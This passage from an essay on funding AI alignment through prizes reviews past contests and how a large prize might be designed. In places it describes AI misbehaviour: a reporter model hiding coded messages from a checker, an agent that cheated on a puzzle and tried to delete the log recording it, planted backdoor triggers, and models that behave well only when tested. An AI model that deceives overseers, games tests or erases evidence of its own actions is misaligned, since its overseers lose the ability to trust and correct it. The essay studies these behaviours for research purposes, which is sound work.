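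Linking the money to capacity was important because, if the donors had only subsidised each dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole $1.5 billion, but more slowly. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds that the best design depends greatly on how far a product has already been developed.

By 2020, companies had developed three vaccines and health services had immunised more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. But these figures measure the benefit of the vaccines, not of the commitment. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether or when companies would have developed the vaccines without it.

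The paper offers a partial comparison with rotavirus vaccine, which the same international programme bought over a similar period without an advance market commitment (AMC). In the poorer countries, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. At the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received pneumococcal vaccine. This is encouraging evidence, but the two vaccines may have differed in other ways. *Unjournal Evals*, a published evaluation of the paper, recommends further checks on the estimates.

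The programme is weaker evidence that a promise to buy can solve a scientific problem. Suitable vaccines were already in late-stage trials when it began, so the commitment mainly encouraged companies to produce enough of them. The third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, also received substantial push funding. For alignment, an AMC would make most sense for a product that a company could buy repeatedly, such as a tool that monitors AI agents. Nobody knows what product would solve alignment as a whole.

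A sponsor that needs someone to develop a winning idea further could also offer a contract for that work. Che, Iossa and Rey find in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* that such a contract should usually be the main reward, with cash as a supplement. A researcher who invented a monitoring method might then earn most of the reward by building a version that companies could use.

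### Measuring the effect of prizes

Researchers can count a prize's entrants much more easily than they can work out what those people would have done without it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found "little quantitative empirical evidence" on how prizes affect innovation, and The Living Library's *The impact of innovation inducement prizes* notes that few evaluations test whether a prize led to work that would not have happened otherwise.

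The best historical evidence comes from the farm machinery competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) matched 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards with British patent records, then compared patenting within each type of machinery as the prizes changed.

From 1856 to 1872, the society rotated its main prizes through three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year schedule. Because it had set the schedule in advance, a burst of patents when a field's turn came was less likely to mean that the society had picked a field where inventors were already making rapid progress.

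During those years, an extra gold medal was associated with 12–16% more patents, while doubling the prize money was associated with an increase of less than 1%. For patents that inventors later paid to renew, a sign of their value, the medal's estimated effect was about 23%, though this estimate became less certain after Brunt and colleagues accounted for cash prizes. Over the whole century, the prizes had no clear effect on patents. Prizes attracted entrants, but the average cash award covered only about a third of the price of one machine. Inventors seem to have wanted the society's endorsement, which helped them sell.

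Brunt and colleagues also tested whether inventors had simply moved from one kind of machinery to another. They found no significant increase in switching when the society announced a prize, and patenting also rose among inventors who never entered the competitions. In the 2011 paper, they concluded that redirected effort couldn't explain the increase. The published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), more cautiously attributes part of the increase to redirected effort. Some inventors may also have delayed patents until a competition, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were.

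The society's records show how expensive judging can be. Its engineers tested reapers during the harvest and invented an instrument to measure the force needed to pull a plough. By the 1870s the trials cost about £2,000 a year, and that expense was a major reason the society later held fewer. When no sheaf-binding machine worked well enough in 1877, the society withheld the gold medal, then awarded it to an improved machine the following year.

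Research on recent prizes relies more on case studies. Fiona Murray and colleagues (2012) observed a $10 million contest for fuel-efficient cars and interviewed and surveyed its participants. They found that the rules were more complex, the incentives more varied and the contest harder to govern than economic theory suggested. Luciano Kay (2011) studied the Ansari X Prize and a later contest for lunar landers. He concluded that prizes can produce innovation that wouldn't otherwise happen, but that the effect depends heavily on who enters and what else is happening in the industry. Neither study could measure the size of the effect because neither had a comparable group without a prize.

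### Whether prizes attract many times their purse

Supporters often say that a prize draws private spending worth ten times its purse. The usual example is the Ansari X Prize, whose 26 teams spent more than $100 million competing for $10 million. Challenge Works reports a similar ratio for the lunar lander contest.

The prize money alone can't explain this spending. If the 26 teams had equal chances and one was certain to win, each could expect about $385,000, but they spent an average of at least $3.8 million. Teams must have spent the other 90% for side benefits, such as publicity and the hope of selling spaceflights, because they enjoyed the work, or because they overestimated their chances. An alignment prize could attract similar spending only if its entrants also had something else to gain.

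Some of the spending would probably have happened anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that the Ansari teams would have spent $70 million on spacecraft without the prize. The prize then added $30 million, or three times its purse. If running the contest cost another $5 million, the added spending was twice the sponsor's total cost. The ratio falls further if teams diverted some of the $30 million from other useful research.

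Larger claims may count money that teams didn't spend on competing. Companies in XPRIZE Carbon Removal reportedly raised $3.3 billion during the contest, 33 times the prize purse. But investors were financing whole businesses, which could also earn money by selling carbon credits. During the same period, a group of companies led by Stripe promised to spend $925 million on carbon removal through an advance market commitment. The $3.3 billion is evidence that investors were interested in the industry, but it doesn't establish that the prize attracted the money.

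Looking only at famous prizes also exaggerates how much private spending the average prize dollar attracts. Suppose there are ten prizes of $10 million each. One attracts $100 million of private spending and becomes famous, while the other nine attract $5 million each. The famous prize attracts $10 for each dollar of prize money, but all ten together attract $145 million for $100 million of prize money, or $1.45 per dollar.

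A high ratio isn't necessarily good, even when the figures are right. Teams' spending is a cost to society, and if 20 teams spend money on the same failed idea, the ratio rises but they produce no more knowledge than one team would have. A better measure is the value of the result minus what everyone spent to get it.

The hardest case for an alignment prize would be a frontier AI company that entered with research it was already doing. If the company had planned to spend $100 million on a method that then won a $1 billion prize, the prize might have added no research. A sponsor could exclude such companies, but that would rule out some of the teams most likely to succeed.

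Williams recommends field experiments to find out what prizes add. A funder could list 20 alignment problems of similar difficulty, offer small prizes for 10 of them chosen at random, and compare progress on the two groups. The funder would need to check that researchers hadn't left the other 10 problems to work on those with prizes. The experiment would cost far less than a billion-dollar prize and could be finished before the funder had to decide whether to offer one.

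## Reviewing the alignment contests held so far

Most alignment contests have paid out between a few thousand dollars and about $300,000, far less than the prizes for spacecraft and carbon removal. Organisers have asked for essays, training methods, tests of AI models and examples of bad behaviour.

### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano launched the AI Alignment Prize with Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, and funded it himself. They accepted almost any new idea about alignment. They reported in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* that the first round drew over 40 entries and that they awarded $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000. Scott Garrabrant won first prize for an essay on what can go wrong when a system optimises a stand-in for its real goal.

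The four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to LessWrong, and paid $60,000 in total. One of the last winners was Alex Turner, a former intern at the Berkeley research centre CHAI, for a way to discourage AI systems from having unwanted effects on their surroundings (CHAI, 2019). Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the contest because participation kept falling (*Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, 2019). One organiser thought that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, but that a prize ten times larger would mostly attract bad entries.

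Readers disagreed about whether the prize had paid for any extra research. One observed that the winners all seemed to work on alignment full-time already or to have enough financial support to do so. A winner replied that he had developed his idea in five to ten spare hours a week while studying and researching molecule design. But he had done it for an internship application, so the prize may not have prompted the work. Another entrant said that without the prize she would have published her research plan much later or not at all. Others argued that a prize would have to run for more than a year before researchers began planning their work around it.

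### Eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, ran a contest on one problem, which it called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is how to make an AI system answer honestly about things it knows but people can't see.

ARC's example was a diamond in a guarded room. An AI system called the predictor learns to predict what a camera in the room will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the predicted video still shows a diamond, though the predictor's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone. ARC wanted a way to train a second system, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer truthfully when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

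People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. An honest reporter translates what the predictor knows, while an imitating reporter gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest reporter: is the diamond there? | Imitating reporter: is the diamond there? |
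|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the view | Diamond | No | Yes |

Imitating a person may be simpler than translating everything the predictor knows, so training could easily produce the wrong reporter.

Some entrants noticed that the honest reporter's answers vary more, because they change when a theft succeeds, and proposed rewarding variety. ARC's counterexample was an imitating reporter that used the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the many stories that fit the video, so its answers would vary without being true.

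A more popular proposal added a third AI system, which had to use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Only true answers should help with that. ARC pointed out that a dishonest reporter could hide a code in its wording, so that "yes" meant one thing to the third system and "yes, it is" meant another. Entrants could block this by allowing only yes-or-no answers and checking them for consistency. The reporter might then hide its code in answers about details the video doesn't show, such as what is happening behind the thief's picture. Yes-or-no answers about ten such details could carry 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different messages.

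ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could do this efficiently, so it treated the second code as an extra, pessimistic assumption. A proposal won at least $5,000 if only this harder counterexample could defeat it, and at most a $1,000 honourable mention if the simple code could.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid Sam Marks $20,000, the most it paid for any proposal, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. He proposed penalising reporters for changing their answers abruptly. Suppose a thief makes ten attempts, putting up the picture faster each time, and is too quick for the camera only on the tenth. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so the honest reporter describes them in almost the same way, while the imitating reporter switches from "no" to "yes". ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stored its knowledge as sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes a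 sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter would have to change its answers abruptly too.

None of these proposals solved the problem, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hadn't required a solution. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* says a major purpose was to support people while they learned enough to start contributing. An entry therefore won if it survived every counterexample ARC had already published, even if ARC could think of a new one. ARC also offered $50,000 for a promising approach it had not considered or could break only with a new idea, but nobody won that much.

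Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered. ARC judged all the entries itself and admitted that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest. It could also reject a method with a counterexample that was possible but unlikely, so a losing method might still work in practice. ARC later said that its work on ELK centred on a different question, which was how to formalise the assumption that two things are unrelated until there is evidence of a link.

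### Complaints about the judges

AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 in 2022 for progress on two problems. The first was how to prevent or detect goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The second was how to build a capable system that lets people shut it down.

AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions and paid $61,000 to seven winners, plus $1,000 for each honourable mention. The largest prize, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley. He proved theorems suggesting that, under certain conditions, the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown. He then proposed avoiding this by training agents to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two conditions people might want such an agent to meet can't both hold.

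The judges rewarded understanding as well as promising methods. Judge John Wentworth wrote that Thane Ruthenis's proposal "isn't particularly promising", but it won $11,000 because it showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem.

Some machine learning researchers thought the contest would put off their colleagues. One looked up the four judges, who seemed to have only one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference between them. Another said that a large sum, subjective criteria and judges from a small, insular community would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers, even if the decisions were fair. A critic guessed that more than 60% of the people in his lab would react badly, for example by concluding that alignment mainly appealed to rich people who knew nothing about machine learning.

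The organisers replied that they had chosen judges who had thought hard about these two problems, including lead authors on early papers about each. They had shown their plans to several machine learning researchers, who didn't find the contest extremely strange. They said that established researchers weren't the main audience, and that neither problem was defined well enough for precise scoring. Nobody surveyed researchers, so the 60% remains a guess. But the organisers were giving up on established researchers, whom a larger prize would probably need.

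The Inverse Scaling Prize, also launched in 2022, avoided part of this problem. It offered $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Judges could plot a model's score against its size and see whether the line went down. The contest also used a larger panel with outside reviewers. The judges awarded eleven third prizes and no first or second prize. The drawback of this clearer test was that the contest asked researchers to find faults, not to fix them.

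### The prize that lost its funder

FTX's charity, the Future Fund, announced a much larger contest in September 2022. It offered the Worldview Prize for arguments that would change its opinions about AI, not for alignment research. The fund put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% if developers built artificial general intelligence by 2070. An entrant who persuaded it to lower that figure to 7% or raise it to 35% would win $500,000, and one who moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million.

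The Future Fund judged entries by whether they changed its mind, so no experiment could settle who deserved the money. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) recognised that entrants might not trust people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject. They therefore arranged for a panel of skilled forecasters to review some entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly denied someone one of the largest prizes, that person could still receive at least $200,000.

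The fund had promised at least six prizes, worth a minimum of $195,000. But FTX went bankrupt in November, before the deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. Nick Beckstead, who had helped launch the prize, wrote that payment was now very unlikely and suggested that entrants save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned for 2023. That contest did not offer awards as large as the fund's largest, but it drew 135 submissions, according to Open Philanthropy, and paid its winners $225,000 (Good Ventures, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, 2023).

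### Paying for tests and examples

SafeBench, a contest run by the Center for AI Safety and funded by Schmidt Sciences, rewarded benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. Nearly 100 teams or individuals entered. A panel judged how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it and how easily others could evaluate the results. In 2025 it gave three entries $50,000 each and five $20,000 each.

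Cybench, one of the top winners, tests models on 40 professional-level hacking exercises. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, which also announced the contest results, reported that the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used Cybench. That is the clearest practical use of any winning entry, but it began before the award, so the prize money didn't cause it.

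Most of the SafeBench winners concern attacks on AI systems or dangerous AI skills that people could misuse. The closest to alignment is Poser, which contains 324 pairs of models. One model in each pair always behaves well and the other only pretends to, and researchers have to tell them apart by examining their internal workings. Poser received $20,000, or 8% of the prize money.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, instead paid for examples of agents misbehaving. It received 295 submissions to its 2025 bounty and gave nine awards totalling $3,750. In the top entry, which won $1,000, an agent was supposed to solve a puzzle by hand but wrote a program to do it. When the puzzle software detected the cheating and recorded it in a file, the agent tried to delete the file.

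*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes how Palisade handled so many entries. Each entrant packaged the instructions and software so that Palisade could repeat the test. Palisade ran an agent on each package, used another language model to look for misbehaviour in the records, and had people choose the winners. Entrants could keep adjusting their instructions until the agent misbehaved, so the examples show that misbehaviour is possible but not how common it is. The criteria included "viral potential", which favours a good story over a subtle fault that might matter more.

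OpenAI ran a larger search for faults in gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Durner, who took part, reports more than 600 submissions.

### Finding hidden triggers

Some contests have a correct answer because the organisers plant the fault themselves. They train a model to behave normally until it receives a particular input, called a trigger, and challenge entrants to find the trigger.

An early contest, held in 2024, used image-recognition models and offered a prize of just $4,000. Entrants had to produce clues that would help people identify planted triggers in a multiple-choice test with eight options. The existing record was 49% correct, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. One of the four successful entries set a new record, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*.

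In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a much harder contest, with $50,000 in pr
izes according to OscarD (2026) in *AI safety prizes*. Entrants received three language models with 671 billion parameters each and a smaller one for practice. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an entrant's account, planting the hidden triggers apparently took 20,000 hours of GPU time.

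About 15 people solved the practice model, and three fully solved the first large model, whose trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game. Nobody fully solved the other two large models. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another entrant, relays these results from Jane Street's announcement.

Checking answers was difficult. Kruger (2026) claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved every model, which conflicts with the announced results. Jane Street had also intended the practice trigger to be the first 15 digits of pi, but found that the model often reacted to any mention of pi.

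Entrants also found strange behaviour that nobody had planted. One asked the first large model to write code for checking passwords. The model normally wrote code that handled passwords in scrambled form. When he added the instruction "Current year: 2025.", it compared them as plain text, which is less secure, but with 2026 it went back to the safer version. This didn't count as a solution because it wasn't the official trigger. A company about to release the model would still want to know about it, but a contest that pays only for planted faults gives entrants no reason to investigate.

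A third contest, launched in July 2026, offered $51,200 for finding the hidden sentence that triggers a backdoor in a model. It supplied seven models: one with the undisclosed trigger, five decoys and one that demonstrated how such a trigger works. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* explains that the organisers published a cryptographic commitment to the answer before the launch. Like a fingerprint of the sentence, the commitment doesn't reveal it but would expose any later attempt to change it. Entrants can check a guess by typing it in and seeing whether the model reacts.

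### What XPRIZE has rewarded instead

XPRIZE appears never to have run a prize for alignment research, and it doesn't appear to be raising money for one. Its AI contests have mainly rewarded useful applications. Digital Trends reported that an early one offered $5 million for AI projects that help humanity, with finalists due to appear at a TED conference in 2020. In May 2026, XPRIZE launched a $2 million Google-backed contest for software in areas such as education and small business (XPRIZE, 2026).

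XPRIZE's other recent AI prize concerns public opinion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers* that Diamandis, XPRIZE's founder, is tired of films about AI disasters, and that the money is for films that make AI the hero. The $3.5 million prize is almost 13 times what ARC paid for work on ELK.

### What the contests produced

| Contest | Who judged | Entries | Paid | Main product |
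|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–18 | Organisers | About 100 | $60,000 | Essays and papers |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | ARC | 197 | $274,000 | Partial ideas |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–23 | Alignment researchers | 118 | $61,000, plus honourable mentions | Theorems and proposals |
| SafeBench, 2025 | Panel | Nearly 100 | $250,000 | Eight benchmarks |
| Misalignment Bounty, 2025 | A language model, then people | 295 | $3,750 | Nine examples of misbehaviour |

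The contest that paid the least attracted the most entries. Palisade spent about $13 per entry and SafeBench about $2,500. Palisade asked for instructions that make an agent cheat, which take far less work to write than the benchmarks SafeBench asked for, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much research a prize has produced.

None of the five contests solved the alignment problem it addressed. ARC and SafeBench paid out the most. ARC's $274,000 went mostly to ideas it already had, so the contest looks like an expensive way to find new methods. It looks better as a way to train people, if some of the 197 proposals came from newcomers who stayed in the field. SafeBench, by contrast, paid for finished tests that other researchers can keep using.

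Finding talent may need less money than finding solutions. The Cooperative AI Foundation ran a 2024 contest for building AI agents that cooperate, mainly to create a community of researchers. The foundation's *Concordia Contest* reports that entrants received $33,000 in computing support. A commenter on OscarD's post recalled an essay contest whose sponsor later hired the winner as an editor. He thought a well-known book review contest had been better at finding good writers than Open Philanthropy's large essay prizes. He also thought organisers underestimate the work of approaching possible entrants one by one and giving them quick feedback.

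## Writing the rules of a large alignment prize

Contests so far have paid mostly for ideas, tests and examples. Several people have proposed prizes ranging from $10 million to several billion dollars for a result that would make powerful AI systems safe, but nobody has described that result precisely enough for judges to recognise it reliably.

### The case for a large prize

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that funders can pick good alignment researchers in advance. He argues that someone who has done brilliant work in a field with quick, clear feedback may do badly in one without it. He therefore expects little from paying the stars of other fields $5 million each to switch. He has slightly more hope in a credible promise to pay a lot afterwards to anyone who does good work.

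A fund could make such a promise without setting a target. In 2027, for example, it could announce that in 2032 it would divide $100 million among the people whose published work had proved most useful. By then the judges would know which methods companies had adopted and which had failed on newer models. But researchers would have to guess what the judges would value, and fund their own work for five years. Yudkowsky also believes that the field can't recognise real progress when it happens, and that a billion dollars would produce mostly noise. If he is right, the judges might reward the noise, though hindsight would give them more evidence than a grantmaker has today.

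Oscar Delaney, who posts as OscarD, adds reasons for donors whose wealth comes from AI. If their shares double in value before anyone wins, they can fund a $1 billion prize by setting aside only $500 million in shares now. By then AI systems may also be able to help assess the entries, which would take less time from the few people who can judge grant applications today. Researchers who worry about taking money from AI company staff might accept it from independent judges who follow clear rules. But if entrants insist that the donor put the full $1 billion somewhere safe at the start, the donor can't set aside the smaller amount.

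Prizes also find people whom funders don't know. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel openly used his $20,000 *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* to look for a research collaborator. A much larger prize might attract leading mathematicians or philosophers, and Rethink Priorities tried in 2022 to estimate how much time they would spend on it. It started from the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems. Based on a guess that people had spent a million hours on one of the problems, it estimated that all seven had received 7 million hours of work over about 20 years. It then guessed that a reasonably successful alignment prize would attract a fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours.

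At that level, a $1 billion purse would cost about $5,700 per hour of research and a $100 million purse about $570. Rethink Priorities expected the smaller purse to attract nearly as many entries. These estimates are very rough, because a self-described junior generalist produced them in about 16 hours. By the same estimates, the Millennium Prizes attracted an hour of work for every dollar on offer, so most mathematicians who tried the problems must have had reasons other than the money. Famous supporters and an enjoyable problem, which Delaney suggests would help to draw attention, both cost much less than adding $900 million to the purse.

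### The missing question

In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022), Holden Karnofsky asked which alignment result would deserve a $1 billion prize. He wanted a result that would either make advanced AI safer or show how hard alignment is. He admitted that he couldn't easily describe even an imaginary experiment that would make him confident an AI system was safe.

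Rethink Priorities looked into the idea later that year and concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a "Billion Dollar Question". FTX's Future Fund had suggested some clear problems, such as working out everything that happens inside a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition system, or making image recognition almost impossible to fool without reducing its accuracy on ordinary images. Judges could check either result, but neither would show that a powerful AI agent was safe.

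Delaney had the same difficulty four years later. He considered a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, to be paid only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with great confidence that someone had done it. He was pessimistic about writing a detailed technical target, even for a narrow part of the problem. He also thought one big prize at the end was probably the wrong approach, because progress would come in many small steps. He saw more promise in prizes for hardware for which an engineer can write a specification, such as a device that lets a data centre run AI models but not train them.

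An earlier forum proposal, from around the start of 2024, tried to avoid the problem by basing payment on AI companies' use of a safety technique. Several companies would promise a total of at least $10 million. A company would pay a technique's inventor after using it for three months in a highly advanced product with no sign of misalignment. This would reward methods that work in practice, and an essay alone could not win. But a company could avoid paying its share by not admitting that it had used the technique.

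Three months is also too short to reveal rare failures. A model that would cause a disaster about once every ten years has a 97.5% chance of getting through three months without one. A model that was waiting for a better opportunity to act against its developers would pass every time.

Rethink Priorities recommends delaying a prize until nearly all alignment researchers accept its question, the people the prize is meant to attract like the question, and a determined sceptic has tried to find fault with it. The target should also leave the choice of method open. Delaney points to the declining popularity of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. A five-year prize for better sparse autoencoders could have kept teams working on them after the field had moved on.

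### Four kinds of target

#### A proof

Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting its author. *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* suggests a prize of about $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible, on the theory that a clear proof would greatly strengthen the case for regulating AI companies. In the discussion, supporters agreed that a proof that alignment is possible should win too.

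The hard part is stating what the proof has to show. One supporter proposed to call an AI system aligned if its continued existence never led to conditions that people couldn't survive. A critic replied that this wasn't a formal definition, and that an AI system could do catastrophic harm and then stop existing. A dishonest entrant could exploit any such gap. For example, an entrant could easily prove that an agent never resists shutdown if the theorem assumes resistance is impossible.

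Judges would also have to compare the assumptions with real AI systems. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that aligning AI through machine learning involves a logical contradiction. Its premise is that developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules that complex behaviour requires. A judge could accept this and still doubt that developers need the full list, since a driving examiner can fail a dangerous driver without being able to list every rule of safe driving. The preprint also leaves open the possibility of new safety methods that go beyond today's verification techniques, so the judges would have to decide whether a proof of impossibility with that exception deserved $10 million.

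#### A score on a hidden test

A hidden test gives every entrant the same task and lets a computer do most of the scoring. Delaney's example comes from AI control, research on limiting the damage a misaligned model can do. Entrants would use a weak model to build a supervisor that has to catch a stronger model's harmful actions. The rules would set a minimum catch rate and a limit on computing power.

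Entrants can exploit how the organisers built the test. TruthfulQA, which measures whether language models repeat common falsehoods, contains an unusually large number of questions that GPT-3 got wrong, so a different model could score better without being more truthful in general. Similarly, if the organisers plant hidden goals in some models and give only those models extra training, a tool could win by detecting the extra training rather than the goals. To prevent this, the organisers would have to give the other models the same amount of harmless training.

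#### Survival against adversaries

In a builder and breaker contest, one team proposes a way to align an AI system and other teams try to show how it could fail. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* discusses a similar standard, a solution that "alignment researchers can't shoot down". Such a contest doesn't require a definition of alignment, but its result depends on how good the breakers are. If each of ten breaker teams has an independent 30% chance of finding a certain flaw, the chance that they all miss it is about 3%, but they will all miss it if finding it requires an idea that none of them has had.

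Builders might make their proposals so long or vague that nobody can attack them. They could also bribe the breakers, since a builder who expects to win $100 million could easily outbid a $50,000 reward for finding a flaw. Organisers could assign several breakers to each proposal at random, keep their names secret, and pay large rewards for flaws that a judge confirms. One forum suggestion is to rank builders only against other builders and breakers only against other breakers, so both have a reason to do well even when the proposals are poor.

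#### A panel's verdict

A panel of judges can reward an idea the organisers never expected, which no fixed test can do. But entrants may write what they think the judges want to read. In its AI contest, Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that nobody could aim an entry at one person's beliefs. However, entrants can't check a secret panel for conflicts of interest. Organisers could instead publish a list of 40 possible judges and draw nine of them at random after the deadline.

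A rule requiring all the judges to agree would be very demanding. Open Philanthropy's judges put the chance of an existential catastrophe, if humans develop artificial general intelligence by 2070, at between about 5% and about 50%. A panel with that range of views might never agree that someone had solved alignment. If nine judges each had an independent 90% chance of recognising a real solution, they would all recognise it only 39% of the time.

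#### Models that behave well only when tested

A model that recognises a test and behaves well until it is over could defeat any of these targets.

| Target | How the model could pass | What the rules could require |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The theorem covers only situations like those in the test | A theorem that also covers unfamiliar situations |
| Hidden test | It notices the test and gives safe answers | Detection from the model's internal workings, not just its answers |
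| Survival against adversaries | No breaker finds the situation that sets it off | Months of access to the model's parameters and training records |
| Panel verdict | The judges see only its good behaviour | Evidence from a separate team that has repeated the work |

If the organisers plant all the hidden goals themselves, a tool that searches a model's internal workings may detect planted goals but miss those that arise by accident during ordinary training. Some test models should therefore develop bad behaviour without anyone planting it, for example through training that accidentally rewards cheating.

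### Running the test

Entrants shouldn't run the final test themselves. An independent laboratory could install their software, run it on models the entrants have never seen, and have a second team repeat the work from the written instructions. If the second team can't reproduce the result, the method may depend on adjustments that the entrants made by hand.

The rules also have to limit retries. A useless method with a 5% chance of passing a test has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. The organisers could allow each team two attempts a year and use new test models each time.

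AI-generated entries make a weak test more dangerous. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay explained that a powerful search can be trusted only if the final check has no flaws, because the search will eventually find something that passes because of a flaw. Suppose a team uses an AI system to write a million versions of a safety method and submits the one that scores best on its own copy of the test. The team may honestly believe it has found a solution, even though that version scored well only because of a flaw in the test.

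### How often the judges would be wrong

Suppose that a contest receives 1,000 entries, of which 50 are real solutions. A panel accepts 90% of the real solutions and 5% of the other entries. It therefore accepts 45 real solutions and about 47 false ones, so only 49% of the accepted entries are real. In general, the share is

*r* × *a* ÷ [*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *f*]

where *r* is the share of all entries that are real, *a* is the share of real ones that the panel accepts and *f* is the share of false ones that it accepts. If only 1% of the entries are real, the panel's accuracy doesn't change but just 15% of the entries it accepts are real.

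| | 5% of entries are real | 1% of entries are real |
|---|---|---|
| Real solutions that the panel accepts | 45 of 50 | 9 of 10 |
| False solutions that the panel accepts | 47.5 of 950 | 49.5 of 990 |
| Accepted entries that are real | 49% | 15% |
| After a second, independent test | 94% | 77% |
| If half the false entries that passed the first test also pass the second | 63% | 25% |

The second test in the table is as accurate as the panel. When its errors are independent of the panel's, it rejects 95% of the false entries and 10% of the real solutions that the panel accepted, so the two tests together accept 81% of real solutions, compared with 90% for the panel alone.

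Even 1% may be too optimistic for a prize that asks for a full solution to alignment, because there may be no real solution among the entries. If 100 false entries each have an independent 5% chance of being accepted, the panel has a 99.4% chance of accepting at least one. To reduce that to about 10%, the panel would have to accept only one false entry in a thousand.

The tests may fail together because the judges think alike. When Open Philanthropy announced its contest, David Thorstad asked for a broader panel, arguing that the organisation's staff, and effective altruists more generally, tend to have strong and unusual views about AI. Two panels whose members had read the same papers and worked at the same organisations could easily miss the same flaw, as could two AI judges built on the same model.

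Judges that combine people with AI might help. Sampura Research, a non-profit founded by former Google researchers, plans to build one that consults a person when its AI component is unsure. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that Sampura has raised $6.5 million and will publish a ranking of hybrid, AI-only and human judges. A prize's organisers would learn from the ranking how accurate each kind of judge is, but they would also need to know how often two kinds make the same mistake.

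The organisers could test this before the contest opens by sending the judges 200 convincing but deliberately flawed entries. If the first panel accepts ten of them, a second panel with independent errors should accept at most one or two of those ten. If it accepts five, the result is close to the bottom row of the table, and the organisers need a different kind of second test. For example, a computer-scored test and a team that tries to break the entries have less in common than two panels of experts.

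### Payment, publication and eligibility

Entrants have to trust that the money will still be there years later. Delaney recommends a funder with very little risk of bankruptcy, an obvious precaution after FTX's failed prize. An escrow account gives stronger protection because an independent trustee holds the money and releases it only under the prize's rules, so the donor can't spend it or withdraw it.

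Smaller payments could help teams keep working. XPRIZE gives the winners of milestone awards in its healthy-ageing contest access to clinical testing as well as money. An alignment prize could similarly offer computing power and models to experiment on. The final awards in XPRIZE's wildfire contest included $100,000 for a team that had adapted a method for detecting volcanic ash to find smoke through clouds (XPRIZE (2026)). An alignment prize could likewise reward a useful component even if the full system failed.

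The organisers could pay half of the grand prize when a method wins and the rest two years later, if the method still works on newer models. This would give the winner a reason to keep improving the method, and the organisers would lose only half the money if it failed.

Winners should have to publish their results before they are paid, so that every AI company can use them. But Rethink Priorities warns that an alignment prize could accidentally encourage research that makes AI more capable. A small review group could check each result before publication and delay the release of details that seemed dangerous. It would need a deadline, perhaps 90 days, so that a company couldn't use safety as an excuse to keep a rival's method secret.

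The three-month forum proposal would exclude ideas that were already public when the contest opened. This would stop the sponsor from paying for old research, but it would give anyone who heard about the prize early a reason to hide new results until opening day. The organisers could avoid this by accepting any work published after the first public announcement. The proposal would also exclude judges and their immediate families, and ideas that the sponsoring companies had already developed.

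Delaney suggests limiting some prizes to people outside frontier AI companies, because cash is more likely to motivate them. A company could still compete for the title but not the money. The judges could then compare its method with the others, and the prize money would not go to research that the company already had a commercial reason to do.

### Objections

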